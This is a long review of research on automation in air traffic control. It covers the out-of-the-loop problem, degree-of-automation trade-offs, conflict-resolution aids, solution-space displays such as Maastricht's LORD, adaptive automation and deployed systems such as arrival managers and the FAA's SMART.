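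People who supervise a task tend to be slower to notice a problem and take the task back than people who were doing it all along. This is called the *out-of-the-loop* problem. De Rooij and colleagues report a possible sign of it in an experiment in which six controllers could hand individual flights to an automated system. The controllers seemed to pay less attention to those flights, as if they had erased them from their mental picture. That makes it harder to find a conflict between a delegated flight and one the controller still directs.

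Delegating some flights to automation is partly meant to let controllers stop thinking about them. If controllers use the time they save to study the rest of the traffic, automation could improve their situation awareness.

Controllers can also build a new picture of the traffic quickly when they know they need one. At Maastricht, a controller starting a shift takes over in a minute or two, after the outgoing controller briefs them on flights that might need extra attention. Controllers get no such briefing when automation fails without alerting them.

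### The lumberjack effect

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, led by the psychologist Linda Onnasch, examined what happens as systems take over more of a task. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes the results. As the degree of automation (DOA) rises, people perform better and have less work while the automation functions, but they are less aware of the situation and cope worse when it fails. This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, after the saying about trees that the higher they are, the harder they fall.

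Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis ranked the versions of each system by degree of automation and by outcome. It recorded a tie wherever the difference was not statistically significant. A correlation of +1 means the outcome rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means it fell with every step.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
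|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures show how consistently the outcomes changed, but not by how much. A delay of one second counts the same as a delay of one minute if both are significant.

Five experiments found that situation awareness fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose. The measure of awareness overlaps with performance after the automation fails, because the meta-analysis counted errors such as following wrong advice as signs of poor awareness.

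The harm increased most when automation went from analysing a situation to selecting an action. Among experiments that compared the two, the correlation between degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90. In air traffic control, this is the step from a conflict alert to a resolution advisory, so the finding would be important if it held up. But the figure appears to rest on only two experiments, and most of the full set of 18 experiments used students.

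Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same pattern among licensed nuclear power plant crews. The crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, either manually or with one of three degrees of automated support. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

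This result fits Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier view, put forward in their reply to Kaber, that simple and complex systems differ in kind. If they do, results from simple laboratory tasks may not carry over to a control room, even if many of those results agree.

Wickens and colleagues made several objections. The most important is that the failure was in a valve in the plant, not in the support system. A system that helps operators deal with a faulty valve should help more as it does more. The equivalent in air traffic control would be a pilot who ignores an instruction while the conflict tool works correctly. Controllers do have to handle such events, but studying them doesn't test what happens when the tool is wrong.

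They also criticised the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Similarly, any controller could say that the A320's level matters before approving a climb for the 737, but the climb is safe only if the controller knows what that level is.

The experiment also had only eight crews, perhaps too few to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest they felt more out of the loop with more automation. Wickens and colleagues also object that the experiment didn't measure routine performance, but this matters less, because the claims about awareness and failures can be tested without that measure.

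The reply shows that the nuclear experiment doesn't refute the lumberjack effect, but it provides no new evidence that the effect occurs in complex work. Wickens and colleagues themselves call that an open question.

### Highlighting conflicts or resolving them

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) made the comparison more recently in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, testing 204 students at the University of Western Australia in a simulation of air traffic control. The students accepted aircraft into a sector, handed them off at the other side and prevented conflicts in between. The sector held about eight aircraft at a time.

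All the students first practised without help for half an hour. Half of them then worked with an aid that highlighted every pair of aircraft on converging paths at the same level. Some of these pairs would pass safely, so the student had to judge each one and intervene if necessary. The other half had a system that resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet, and logged the change on a second monitor.

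Each student worked through three half-hour scenarios containing 30 conflicts in all. Both systems handled 24 of them correctly (80% reliability) and missed the same six. The students had to find and resolve those six themselves, a situation researchers call *return to manual*.

Students with the resolving system took 12.1 seconds longer on average to deal with the conflicts it had missed. In that time, the 737 and the 777 would get about 2.2 nautical miles closer to each other. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved.

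The delay fits the out-of-the-loop explanation, but Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, and the delay could have other causes. Students with the highlighting aid spent the whole session judging pairs of aircraft, so they had more recent practice. They also intervened more often when two aircraft would have passed safely. In the race model, they may have had a lower threshold for "conflict", which would explain both their speed and their false alarms.

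Students using the resolving system reported slightly lower workload and engagement than those using the highlighting aid, but neither difference was clearly significant, and fatigue was about the same. They trusted their system considerably more, although both systems missed the same conflicts. One reason may be that the highlighting aid also marked 18 near-misses, which could have looked like mistakes.

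Every three minutes, the simulation paused and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. Griffiths and colleagues used the two ratings before each failure to predict whether the student would resolve the missed conflict. They compared each rating with that student's own average:

| One point above the student's own average | Change in the odds of resolving a missed conflict | Example: a student who usually resolves 80% |
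|---|---|---|
| Workload | Divided by 1.75 | 70% |
| Fatigue | Divided by 1.40 | 74% |
| Trust | Multiplied by 1.36 | 84% |

(The 80% is an invented starting point.)

Students who were more tired than the others on average also resolved fewer missed conflicts. The researchers found no evidence that these relationships differed between the two systems.

Even with the resolving system, students missed more when they felt busier than usual. This complicates a common explanation of the out-of-the-loop problem, that people stop paying attention because they have too little to do. Too little work may still cause problems over a long, quiet shift.

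Higher trust went with better performance, which seems odd because people who trust a system more might check it less. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust rose as students learned to predict what the automation would do. A simpler possibility is that students felt more trust when they were coping well. The researchers analysed workload, fatigue and trust separately, so the results don't show whether each has an effect of its own.

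The 2025 experiment's trust finding also needs confirming because it did not reproduce an earlier result from the same group. In the earlier experiment, 102 students used the same resolving system, and a rise in trust was followed by slower responses to conflicts the system missed, especially among students who already trusted it more than most. Until the results agree, a control centre has little basis for using trust ratings to predict who will miss a failure.

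### Resolving conflicts that the system found

In a NASA simulation in May 2015, Mercer, Gomez and colleagues tested whether controllers resolve conflicts differently when they haven't detected the conflicts themselves (*Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*). The participants were eight retired American controllers with about 25 years' experience on average. In one condition, they watched the traffic for conflicts and pressed a key when they found one. In the other, the radar display showed no aircraft until the system detected a conflict. All the traffic then appeared, with the two conflicting aircraft highlighted, and disappeared once the conflict was resolved.

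Controllers gave an instruction within 30 seconds in 59% of cases when they had detected the conflict themselves, and in 49% of cases when the system had detected it. This suggests that finding a conflict helps a controller start resolving it.

Much of the head start could come from how the researchers measured time. Timing began when the controller pressed the key, so anyone who started planning before then looked faster than they were. When the system detected the conflict, timing began as soon as the traffic appeared, and the controllers might then have had to untangle overlapping labels before they could read them.

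The advantage also disappeared when the researchers left out the 20-minute runs and looked only at the hour-long ones. In *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, Mercer, Gabets and colleagues report that controllers then responded within 30 seconds to 53% of the conflicts they had found themselves and 51% of those the system had found. On average, they took longer with conflicts they had found themselves (68 seconds against 45), although the difference was not quite significant. The researchers suggest that controllers who had to search for conflicts grew more tired in the long runs.

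But screen recordings showed that controllers who had been watching the traffic sometimes delayed an instruction on purpose, because it would work better as part of a larger plan. When the traffic appeared only with a conflict, controllers tended to "see and fix", dealing with the immediate problem soon after it appeared. This is probably the simulation's most useful finding, because a tool that makes controllers respond faster could also make them plan less.

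However, the blank display may have caused some of the "see and fix" behaviour. If a controller turned an aircraft off its route and the conflict went away, the display went blank before the controller could turn the aircraft back. Controllers could switch the display on by hand, but some found this cumbersome. A change of level needed less follow-up, so it was more convenient.

The researchers measured awareness during the hour-long runs by asking yes-or-no questions about the traffic every three minutes:

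| | Controller finds conflicts | System finds conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, normal traffic | 78% | 75% |
| Correct answers, 20% more traffic | 74% | 70% |
| Average time for a correct answer | 6.1 s | 7.1 s |
| Workload (1 to 6), normal traffic | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Workload (1 to 6), 20% more traffic | 3.1 | 2.1 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but the extra second was. That seems a small effect, given that controllers couldn't see the traffic for part of the run. One reason may be that the questions were an imprecise measure, since guessing alone gives 50% correct. If controllers guessed whenever they didn't know, 75% correct means they knew only about half the answers.

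Mercer and colleagues also found hints that better awareness went with faster resolutions when controllers found the conflicts themselves, but with slower ones when the system found them. Neither correlation was quite significant. The second may have arisen because the display stayed on for longer during slower resolutions, perhaps giving controllers more time to look at the traffic.

An earlier NASA simulation, run in 2012, gave controllers a resolution only when they asked for one. Homola, Morey and colleagues report in *Analysis of Interactive Conflict Resolution Tool Usage in a Mixed Equipage Environment* that the system detected conflicts automatically, but controllers often understood the situation before they asked for a resolution. They requested resolutions for 22% of the conflicts they were shown, and carried out 46% of the 258 they received. They turned down more than half, which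 suggests they understood the situation well enough to form their own view, although practical matters such as which controller was responsible for the aircraft also seemed to affect their choices.

### Less awareness but better performance

More automation can reduce awareness without making performance worse. In a study for the FAA, *Decision support automation research in the en route air traffic control environment*, Heiney and Willems (2002) tested sixteen certified controllers with three sets of equipment. The first had paper flight strips, which list each flight's details. The second had electronic strips that also indicated conflicts. The third had a conflict probe and a tool for trying out a route change before issuing it.

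Situation awareness fell and workload rose as automation increased. Yet where expert observers saw a difference in performance, controllers performed better with more automation. This is possible because controllers can rely on a tool for information they no longer keep in mind. Their lower awareness would affect performance only when the tool was missing information.

The study also recorded where the controllers looked. With more automation, the data controller, who assists the one talking to the pilots, looked less at the radar and more at the tool. This may explain the drop in awareness. Perhaps it also explains the extra work, because the tool gave the controller another display to deal with. Automation lowered workload in NASA's simulation, but there it removed the task of searching for conflicts and left the controllers with nothing to look at for part of the time.

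### From high automation to malfunction

Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, tested professional controllers under three conditions in one continuous simulation. For the first eight minutes, the controllers had a high level of automation, including a system that resolved conflicts by slightly changing aircraft speeds and marked the flights it was handling with a clock symbol. The tools then disappeared for eight minutes, leaving controllers with roughly what they use at work today. When the tools returned, they had faults. For example, the system marked some conflicts as being handled when it was doing nothing about them.

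Traffic was heavy throughout, with more than fifteen aircraft at a time and up to three conflicts to solve at once. Twenty controllers took part, and the researchers analysed data from seventeen.

Borghini and colleagues found no significant difference among the three phases in the controllers' ratings of their own performance, an expert's ratings of it, or a measure based on brain activity. They suggest that controllers try to perform at their best whatever the situation.

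That may be true, but the experiment is poor evidence that controllers can cope with failing automation. The paper doesn't report how many conflicts the controllers resolved or how often aircraft came too close to each other. Instead, its performance index divides the expert's rating by the controller's own rating and then by the time the controller took to answer a pop-up question. If the expert gives a 4, a controller who also gives a 4 scores half as much as one who gives a 2, even if both answer equally fast and handle the traffic equally well.

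All the controllers also went through the phases in the same order. They handled traffic for eight minutes with the extra tools and then eight minutes without them before the faults appeared. That second period of manual work may have been enough to restore their situation awareness. To test that, the researchers would need another group that went straight from working automation to faulty automation.

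### Vigilance over a longer session

Eight minutes is also short compared with a spell of duty. *Vigilance*, the ability to stay alert for something that rarely happens, tends to decline with time. Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, tried to track it from brain activity. They first had thirteen students press a key whenever a red circle appeared, and the students were significantly slower by the ninth minute.

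They then analysed recordings from ten Italian controllers who supervised simulated arrivals and departures at Munich for 45 minutes. The automation did most of the work, and the controllers had to intervene only if it failed to keep two aircraft apart. The vigilance index fell significantly over the session. It also fell in a second session, in which the level of automation changed according to the controller's measured vigilance.

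The way the researchers built the index makes it hard to tell whether the decline is real. For the controllers, they trained it to distinguish the first five minutes of a highly automated 15-minute run from the last five, assuming that vigilance was high at the start and low at the end. Such an index could reflect anything in the recording that changes with time, including ordinary tiredness. In the students, it correlated only weakly with reaction time (−0.24). A stronger test would be to introduce a failure early in some sessions and late in others, and check whether controllers with a lower index take longer to notice it.

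### Losing skill over years

A controller who has lost track of the traffic can regain awareness by studying the display for a minute or two, but regaining a forgotten skill, such as solving a difficult conflict, takes training.

None of the experiments in this section can show how much skill controllers lose over the years. The students with the resolving system went without regular practice for at most an hour and a half. NASA's retired controllers had learned the job long before they used its experimental tools, so their results are weak evidence about controllers who have worked with automated advice from the first day.

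De Rooij and colleagues warn that controllers may lose their skills if they only supervise, but give no data on how fast this happens. They propose that the system handle some flights completely while controllers direct the rest to stay in practice. The system would start with the "basic" flights, which need little monitoring or thought, and controllers would concentrate on the harder ones.

Handling only the difficult flights could keep experienced controllers in practice, but it might cause problems for new ones, who usually learn on simple traffic. Controllers also learn from ordinary traffic where conflicts often occur in their sector, so a trainee without that experience might take longer to learn which situations are ordinary.

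A centre could measure skill loss by testing its controllers on the same kinds of simulated traffic without the tool, once before the tool is introduced and every year afterwards. It would need a comparison group at a centre without the tool, because controllers' performance also changes with age and experience. The tests should include planning solutions as well as finding conflicts, since a tool that proposes manoeuvres could leave controllers good at spotting problems but out of practice at solving them.

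## Which designs help while leaving the choice open?

Some of the students in Navia and colleagues' study saw a conflict among three aircraft but apparently couldn't work out how to solve it. A system can help with that by showing which manoeuvres would be safe, without picking one. Designers call this a solution-space display.

The best-known version is the solution space diagram. A red area around an aircraft's symbol marks the headings and speeds that would bring that aircraft within 5 miles of another. The controller can choose any heading and speed outside the red area.

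### How the display finds the forbidden headings

The calculation starts from relative velocity, which is how one aircraft moves as seen from another. Suppose the 737 flies east at 453 knots and the 777 flies north at 486. Seen from the 777, the 737 moves east at 453 knots and south at 486. The 737 starts 45.2 miles west and 48.5 miles north of the 777, so in this view it is heading straight for the 777.

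Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution space path planning*, give a formula for how close two aircraft on straight, converging tracks will come. Let *x* and *y* be the 737's position east and north of the 777, and *a* and *b* its relative velocity east and north:

closest distance = |*ay* − *bx*| / √(*a*² + *b*²)

Here *x* = −45.2, *y* = 48.5, *a* = 453 and *b* = −486. The top line comes to almost zero, so the aircraft would collide. If the 737 turns right by 13 degrees, it flies 441 knots east and 102 knots south. That makes *a* = 441 and *b* = −588, and the closest distance is about 7 miles.

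Geometry can identify all the velocities that would bring the 737 too close to the 777. Two lines can be drawn from the 737 that just touch a circle with a 5-mile radius around the 777. The aircraft will lose separation if the 737's velocity relative to the 777 points between those lines. The aircraft start 66 miles apart, so each line is 4.3 degrees from the direction of the 777. Adding the 777's own velocity converts these relative velocities into ones the 737 could fly, which the display shows as a red triangle.

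At the 737's present speed, the triangle covers every heading from about 9 degrees left to 9 degrees right. A larger right turn takes the 737 behind the 777, and a larger left turn takes it in front. (The formula also rules out a sliver of headings near an 86-degree left turn, but that conflict would be more than an hour away, so a display with a time limit would leave it out.)

| Change to the 737 | Closest distance to the 777 |
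|---|---|
| None | 0 miles |
| 5 degrees right | 2.7 miles |
| 35 knots slower | 2.6 miles |
| 5 degrees right and 35 knots slower | 5.1 miles |
| 13 degrees right | 7.0 miles |
| 20 degrees right | 10.8 miles |

A controller who tried the small turn and the small speed change separately would reject both. The diagram shows that together they are just enough.

It also shows that after three minutes of waiting, the distance between the aircraft has halved and the smallest safe right turn has doubled to about 18 degrees.

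The calculation assumes that the 777 flies straight on and that the 737 turns instantly. Zou and colleagues note that controllers usually add a margin for such uncertainties. If the display required 7 miles instead of 5, the red area would extend to 13 degrees on each side. The diagram covers one aircraft at a time, so a controller who wants to turn both slightly has to try one turn and then look at the other aircraft's diagram.

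### LORD at Maastricht

In March 2024, Eurocontrol's Maastricht centre introduced a display of this kind, the Lateral Obstacle and Resolution Display (LORD). According to Zou and colleagues, it uses the same velocity calculation. TU Delft (2024) reports that Maastricht's controllers previously had software that identified potential conflicts but left them to find solutions. The university's researchers developed the idea, Maastricht's engineers built the tool, and controllers can adjust it to their preferences.

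TU Delft says LORD makes decisions faster and more intuitive, but its announcement gives no measurements, and the university is describing its own idea. The display's introduction at a centre handling up to 5,500 flights a day shows that the centre considered it fit for daily work, but not whether controllers now choose different solutions.

Other solution-space displays show places instead of velocities. One marks where an aircraft could detour without causing a conflict or arriving too late. *Solution-Space-based ATC support for 4DT heterogeneous aircraft-mix control* reports an experiment in which novices used this display and a related one to reroute traffic around a sudden storm. The novices made all the decisions, and the displays worked well even with a mix of aircraft types and speeds.

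### Does a display of safe areas also steer?

The solution space diagram steers attention, at least among novices. In *Augmented Visual Feedback*, Eisma, Borst and colleagues (2020) showed 24 engineering students still pictures of two converging aircraft and gave them ten seconds to press a key if they saw a conflict. One group also saw the diagram on one of the aircraft, and it was always right.

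| | Without diagram | With diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts detected | 79.1% | 93.4% |
| False alarms | 17.5% | 14.6% |
| Average time to detect a conflict | 4.6 s | 2.5 s |
| Looking time on the aircraft that could carry the diagram | 29% | 57% |
| Looking time on the other aircraft | 25% | 13% |

Students with the diagram detected more conflicts, and detected them faster, with no significant difference in false alarms. But they looked about half as much at the second aircraft, so they would have had less chance of noticing if the diagram had been wrong.

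Some students also misread the diagram. A line shows the aircraft's present heading and speed, and there is a conflict only if the tip of the line is in the red area. In six of the safe pictures, the line crossed the red area but ended outside it, and 27% to 36% of the students with the diagram reported a conflict. Training would probably fix this, and controllers would get more training than the brief instructions the students received.

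Eisma and colleagues didn't ask anyone to resolve a conflict, so their results don't directly show which manoeuvre people would choose, but there are reasons to expect the diagram to affect that choice too. It shows headings and speeds but not levels, so a controller looking at it may be less likely to think of the delayed descent that would also separate the 737 and the 777. It also gives speed changes as much prominence as turns, although controllers normally prefer turns. Some trainees in Westin's follow-up seemed to use speed more when their display showed the whole range.

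Controllers may also be drawn to headings near the edge of the red area. Right turns of 10 and 20 degrees are both outside the red, but the first leaves 5.4 miles of separation and the second nearly 11. A controller who would have left 7 miles unaided might settle for less because the display marks it as safe.

A centre could measure how the display conditions controllers' choices by comparing their solutions with and without it. The effect is likely to be weaker than that of a proposed solution, because the display leaves many options open, but it still determines which options are easy to see.

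### Adding a route to the safe area

Zou and colleagues say that solution-space displays, which leave the choice open, support controllers well but don't necessarily make traffic more efficient. Controllers using them often miss the best solution, they say, so they propose an algorithm that searches the safe area for a route.

The algorithm starts at the aircraft's position and calculates which points the aircraft could fly to next without a conflict. It discards those that would need too sharp a turn or cause too much delay, then repeats the process from the promising ones until it finds the quickest route to the exit. A display could show the search as a tree of possible routes, so the controller could see which routes the algorithm checked and which constraints ruled out the rejected ones.

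In simulations, Zou and colleagues put twenty aircraft at the same level in a Dutch sector. Their fastest version found conflict-free routes for 91% of aircraft when it could add only one turning point, and for 99% when it could add up to five. It took about 3 milliseconds per aircraft, quick enough to update a route while a controller drags a point across the screen.

By default, the algorithm minimises flight time and treats 5 miles of separation as enough, so its routes will tend to pass close to the forbidden area. In another version, the user can give separation more weight. With twenty aircraft, weighting separation heavily raised the average delay from 13 to 74 seconds, while the average closest distance between pairs rose only from 39 to 41 miles. That average includes many pairs that were never near each other, so it doesn't show how much the tightest gaps improved.

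Zou and colleagues haven't tested the algorithm with controllers. A visible search tree might help controllers judge a route, but once the display draws one best route, it is also recommending an answer. Researchers could measure how much the route changes controllers' choices by showing them the same safe area with and without the route.

### One proposal or several?

A longer list of suggestions leaves more of the choice to the controller, but somebody still has to decide what goes on it and in what order.

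Martijn IJtsma and his colleagues at Delft built a system that shows how such an order arises. *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* (IJtsma, Borst and colleagues, 2022) describes its algorithm, which calculates four solutions to each conflict by turning either aircraft left or right. It then scores each solution on the size of the turn, the time until the aircraft pass, their closest distance, their speeds and any new conflicts. The researchers tuned the weights to match controllers' usual practice, such as sending the slower of two crossing aircraft behind the faster one. The screen showed only the solution with the best score.

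The smallest safe turn in either direction is just over 9 degrees for the 737 and about 8 degrees for the 777. Ranking by the size of the turn puts the 777 first, while ranking by usual practice puts the 737 first because it is slower. Both orders are defensible, but a controller who sees only the top-ranked option can't tell how close the other options were.

An unranked list avoids presenting a near-tie as a clear win, but one option still has to come first, and the controller has more to read. Eurocontrol's ranked lists already took experienced controllers a long time to search. In Layton and colleagues' experiment, pilots were more likely to take the bad route when the computer suggested it without being asked, but the tools being compared differed in several ways.

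There is little direct evidence about ranking in air traffic control. A good test would give controllers the same four turns as a single proposal, a ranked list and a shuffled list, and compare their choices with those of controllers who saw no suggestions. Until then, marking solutions as equivalent when their scores are close is a reasonable compromise.

### Before or after the controller has a plan

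Advice that appears early can become the controller's first idea. One remedy is to require the controller's own judgement before showing the advice. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, doubt that this solves the problem, because the person and the system still analyse the case separately. The person then has to work backwards from the system's answer to its reasons while anchored to their own answer. This argument concerns decision aids in general and is not based on an experiment.

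Kokje and colleagues' face-matching results give another reason for caution, because people who answered first and then saw advice only when it contradicted them agreed with more of the wrong advice. A compulsory first answer also takes time, which a controller might have six minutes before a conflict but not one minute before.

A *critiquing system* waits for the person's plan and then comments on it. If a controller enters a climb for the 737, for example, the system could highlight the A320 at the new level without suggesting an alternative. Holmberg and colleagues describe two related ideas from outside aviation. One system asks questions that prompt people to reconsider their own analysis, and another presents evidence for and against each option without recommending any.

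When a system criticises controllers' plans, they plan first, so its answer can't replace theirs before they have one. The system also logs the original plan and the final instruction, so a centre can see how often criticism changes a decision and whether the change is an improvement.

A controller who has no plan gets no criticism, so criticism wouldn't have helped the students who looked at a conflict and gave no instruction. It can also be based on a wrong assumption about what the controller intends, which was the main difficulty at Delft.

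### Stepping in after poor decisions

The Delft system combined criticism with proposals that took effect unless the participant refused them. It monitored every instruction and counted one as "self-complicating" if it added more imminent conflicts than the best of the four computed turns would have. After one, two or three such instructions, depending on the version, the system sounded an alert and highlighted the aircraft in any new conflict. For the next 30 seconds, it also proposed turns. The participant had 15 seconds to refuse each proposal before the system carried it out.

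The idea was to prevent heavy workload. *Adaptive Automation Based on Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making* (IJtsma, Borst and colleagues, 2017) cites an analysis of operational data in which about half of short-term conflict alerts led to an instruction that set off further alerts.

The eighteen participants were students and staff with some air traffic control training, and none was a professional controller. The researchers excluded two because they performed much worse than the others. Each participant handled the same traffic with each of the three versions and without any intervention. All aircraft flew at one level, and the simulation ran at double speed.

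Safety and efficiency improved most with the strictest version, which stepped in after a single poor decision. With this version, participants had a median of zero short-term alerts per run, compared with two in every other condition. They also needed fewer heading changes than without the system. However, they spent the time they saved on instructions answering proposals, so the total number of actions stayed about the same. The only loss of separation also occurred with the strictest version, after a participant rejected a proposal.

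Workload ratings didn't improve significantly. Mental demand fell slightly, but frustration and effort rose when the system stepped in more often. Acceptance of the system also fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant, and the paper reports no separate test for frustration. These findings are therefore less firm than the safety results.

Participants' comments explain the frustration. One said, "Sometimes I had another plan in my head". Participants often knowingly put two aircraft on conflicting tracks to solve a more urgent problem, intending to turn one of them again later. The system treated the first step as a mistake and proposed something else. To accept the proposal, participants had to abandon their own plan and work out the consequences of a new one.

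Professionals probably plan further ahead than students, so IJtsma and colleagues expect this problem to be worse in real control rooms. They recommend letting the controller set the level of support, or providing information and leaving the decision to the controller, for instance with a solution-space display. These recommendations follow from the complaints, but they didn't test such a display against their system. The display might have caused less frustration but also prevented fewer alerts.

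The experiment also doesn't show what the countdown contributed, because all three versions used it. Participants accepted about 85% of the proposals. In MUFASA, which tested real controllers, whether an unanswered proposal lapsed or took effect made no detectable difference, but the controllers usually answered in time.

The default matters when controllers don't answer a proposal. Suppose they leave 50 of every 1,000 proposals unanswered and 2% of proposals are faulty. If the two are unrelated and the system sends unanswered proposals automatically, it will send one faulty instruction per 1,000 proposals without a controller's answer. If unanswered proposals lapse instead, all 50 conflicts stay unresolved until somebody acts. Sending them may therefore be safer when a collision is close, and letting them lapse when there is plenty of time. But controllers are most likely to leave proposals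 unanswered when they are busy, and heavy traffic may also produce more faulty proposals, so the real number of faulty instructions sent could be well above one per 1,000.

### Handing work back when attention drifts

The Delft system gave participants more help when they seemed to struggle. In *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019) tried giving controllers less help when their attention drifted. Fourteen professional Italian controllers supervised 45 minutes of simulated traffic at Munich, once with automation fixed at a high level and once with the level depending on their brain activity.

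Scalp electrodes recorded the controllers' brain activity, and software turned it into a vigilance index. The system checked the index every five minutes and handed some of the work back to the controller if vigilance had been mostly low. Controllers then had to accept each new aircraft themselves, give it speed and level instructions, and solve conflicts that the automation would otherwise have handled. The system still highlighted those conflicts, and it also pointed out aircraft the controller hadn't looked at for a while.

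With the adjustable system, the index classed controllers as having low vigilance for 39% of the session, down from 60%. They also looked at new aircraft slightly sooner. They reported a slightly higher workload, but the difference was not significant.

These results come from the right people, but they don't show that traffic was safer. The researchers had no measure of how well controllers performed, because the system did nearly everything at the high level of automation. The vigilance index, as described earlier, may partly reflect how long the session has lasted. The quicker first look has a simple explanation, which is that controllers have to look at a new aircraft to accept it by hand.

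The experiment also can't show that the brain signals were necessary. Di Flumeri and colleagues note that switching automation at random times might also have kept controllers more alert, though they expect it would work less well. A fixed schedule of manual work is the obvious comparison because it would be much simpler than using electrodes. Either method would need a check on the moment of handover, because this system returns conflicts to controllers just when it rates their attention lowest.

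### When do explanations help?

An explanation leaves the choice open only if it helps the person reject bad proposals as well as accept good ones. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. In six of them, people responded to a system's proposals. In three of those six, people with more information accepted more of the correct proposals and rejected more of the wrong ones. A fourth found no effect. None of the six found a change in workload, and the effect on response times was mixed.

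This is better evidence for explanations than MAHALO provided, because some of the proposals were wrong. It is weaker evidence about controllers, because nine of the 17 experiments involved military tasks and twelve used people who were not experts in the work. The experts in the other five were nuclear operators, airline pilots and car drivers. One of the six experiments on proposals, however, used an air traffic control task.

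Each experiment also added information in steps, so people with the most detailed display usually saw the system's reasons, predictions and uncertainties together. If they did better, it can be hard to tell which part helped. A controller might need only the predicted closest distance and find the rest distracting.

The location of information also matters. In a set of experiments with licensed nuclear operators, placing information next to the relevant equipment on the display lowered workload and sped up responses. Operators detected fewer problems in the plant when more extensive automation came with its own separate displays. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that those displays drew attention away from the plant. The automation also differed, so location may not be the whole cause, but these results are a reason to put an explanation on the radar picture.

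Explanations can also replace checking. In one of the reviewed studies, airline pilots verified recommended diversions less when the system showed more of its reasoning. Checking less saves time if the explanation contains what the pilots would have looked up, but it is dangerous if the explanation repeats the system's mistake. The computer in Layton and colleagues' experiment could have explained, correctly, that its route stayed clear of the forecast storms without giving the pilots any reason to doubt the forecast. If it had said that the route was safe only if the storms moved as predicted, the pilots would have known to check the storms' movement.

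## Who decides in the systems now in use or on trial?

Controllers and traffic managers already use systems that make suggestions, but few of those suggestions are about keeping two aircraft apart. The table compares four kinds of system in daily use. SMART is a planning system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced in September 2026, and TCAS is the cockpit system that gives pilots resolution advisories.

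| System | What it puts forward | To whom | Time to respond | What refusing costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict probe | A warning that two aircraft may come too close | En-route controllers | Up to about 20 minutes | Nothing if the warning is false; if it is true, the conflict remains |
| Arrival manager | A landing order and a time for each flight | Controllers whose sectors lead to the airport | Roughly 10 minutes to an hour | Other flights in the queue may have to move |
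| SMART | Changes to routes and schedules | FAA traffic managers | Hours or days | Delays, if the forecast was right |
| TCAS | A climb or descent | Pilots | About five seconds | Possibly a collision |

### Conflict probes and arrival managers

A conflict probe leaves nearly all the decision to the controller. The American probe predicts conflicts 20 minutes ahead, and iFACTS, which NATS uses at its Swanwick centre in England, predicts them up to 18 minutes ahead. Both can also check a plan the controller has come up with. A controller who is thinking of climbing an aircraft can try the new level on the display, and the probe shows whether it would cause a conflict.

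Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that operational tools stop there, "without offering suggestions of what actions to take". That is true of these probes and of Maastricht's LORD display, which marks unsafe headings without picking a safe one. It is also true of an older American aid for converging runways, described by the National Research Council, which copies each aircraft on one approach path onto the other path as a "ghost". The controller can see the spacing between the two streams directly, but has to work out how to adjust it.

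Arrival managers are the exception. These tools predict when each flight will reach the airport, put the flights in order and give each one a time. Frankfurt has had one since about 1990, and NATS uses one for Heathrow.

Suppose a runway can take one landing every two minutes, and three flights would reach it at 12:00, 12:01 and 12:02. The arrival manager might assign them 12:00, 12:02 and 12:04. The third flight then has to be delayed by two minutes, and the controller decides how. If it is 200 miles out and flying at 420 knots, slowing by about 27 knots is enough. At 60 miles out it would have to slow by about 80 knots, so the controller may need to direct it off its route instead.

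The tool sets the order and the times, and the controller decides how to meet them. Some versions also suggest what action to take. In 2014 the FAA began showing controllers at some centres a suggested speed that would bring a flight to a given point on time.

In the example, the third flight could instead land second with no delay, which would delay the second flight by three minutes. The total delay is three minutes either way, so the tool's choice rests on a convention, such as first come, first served. A controller who would have chosen the other order can't simply refuse the proposal, because another controller may already be slowing the second flight to fit the plan. Refusing means making a phone call and changing someone else's work. This extra work doesn't depend on how good the proposal is, and it grows as more people act on the plan.

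Carvell and colleagues' statement is therefore too broad, though it is roughly right about the task they studied, resolving conflicts between aircraft en route.

### SMART, from forecast to controller

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) predicts where congestion will develop by combining about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic and controller staffing. Air Space Intelligence developed it under a broader 12-year contract worth $875 million. The FAA began using it on 21 September 2026 for traffic around Washington's Reagan National and Dulles airports and Baltimore/Washington.

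The FAA's two-page fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes SMART as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems and leaves keeping aircraft apart to controllers. It also says SMART will identify "conflicts" before they occur, but these are clashes between schedules, weather and capacity.

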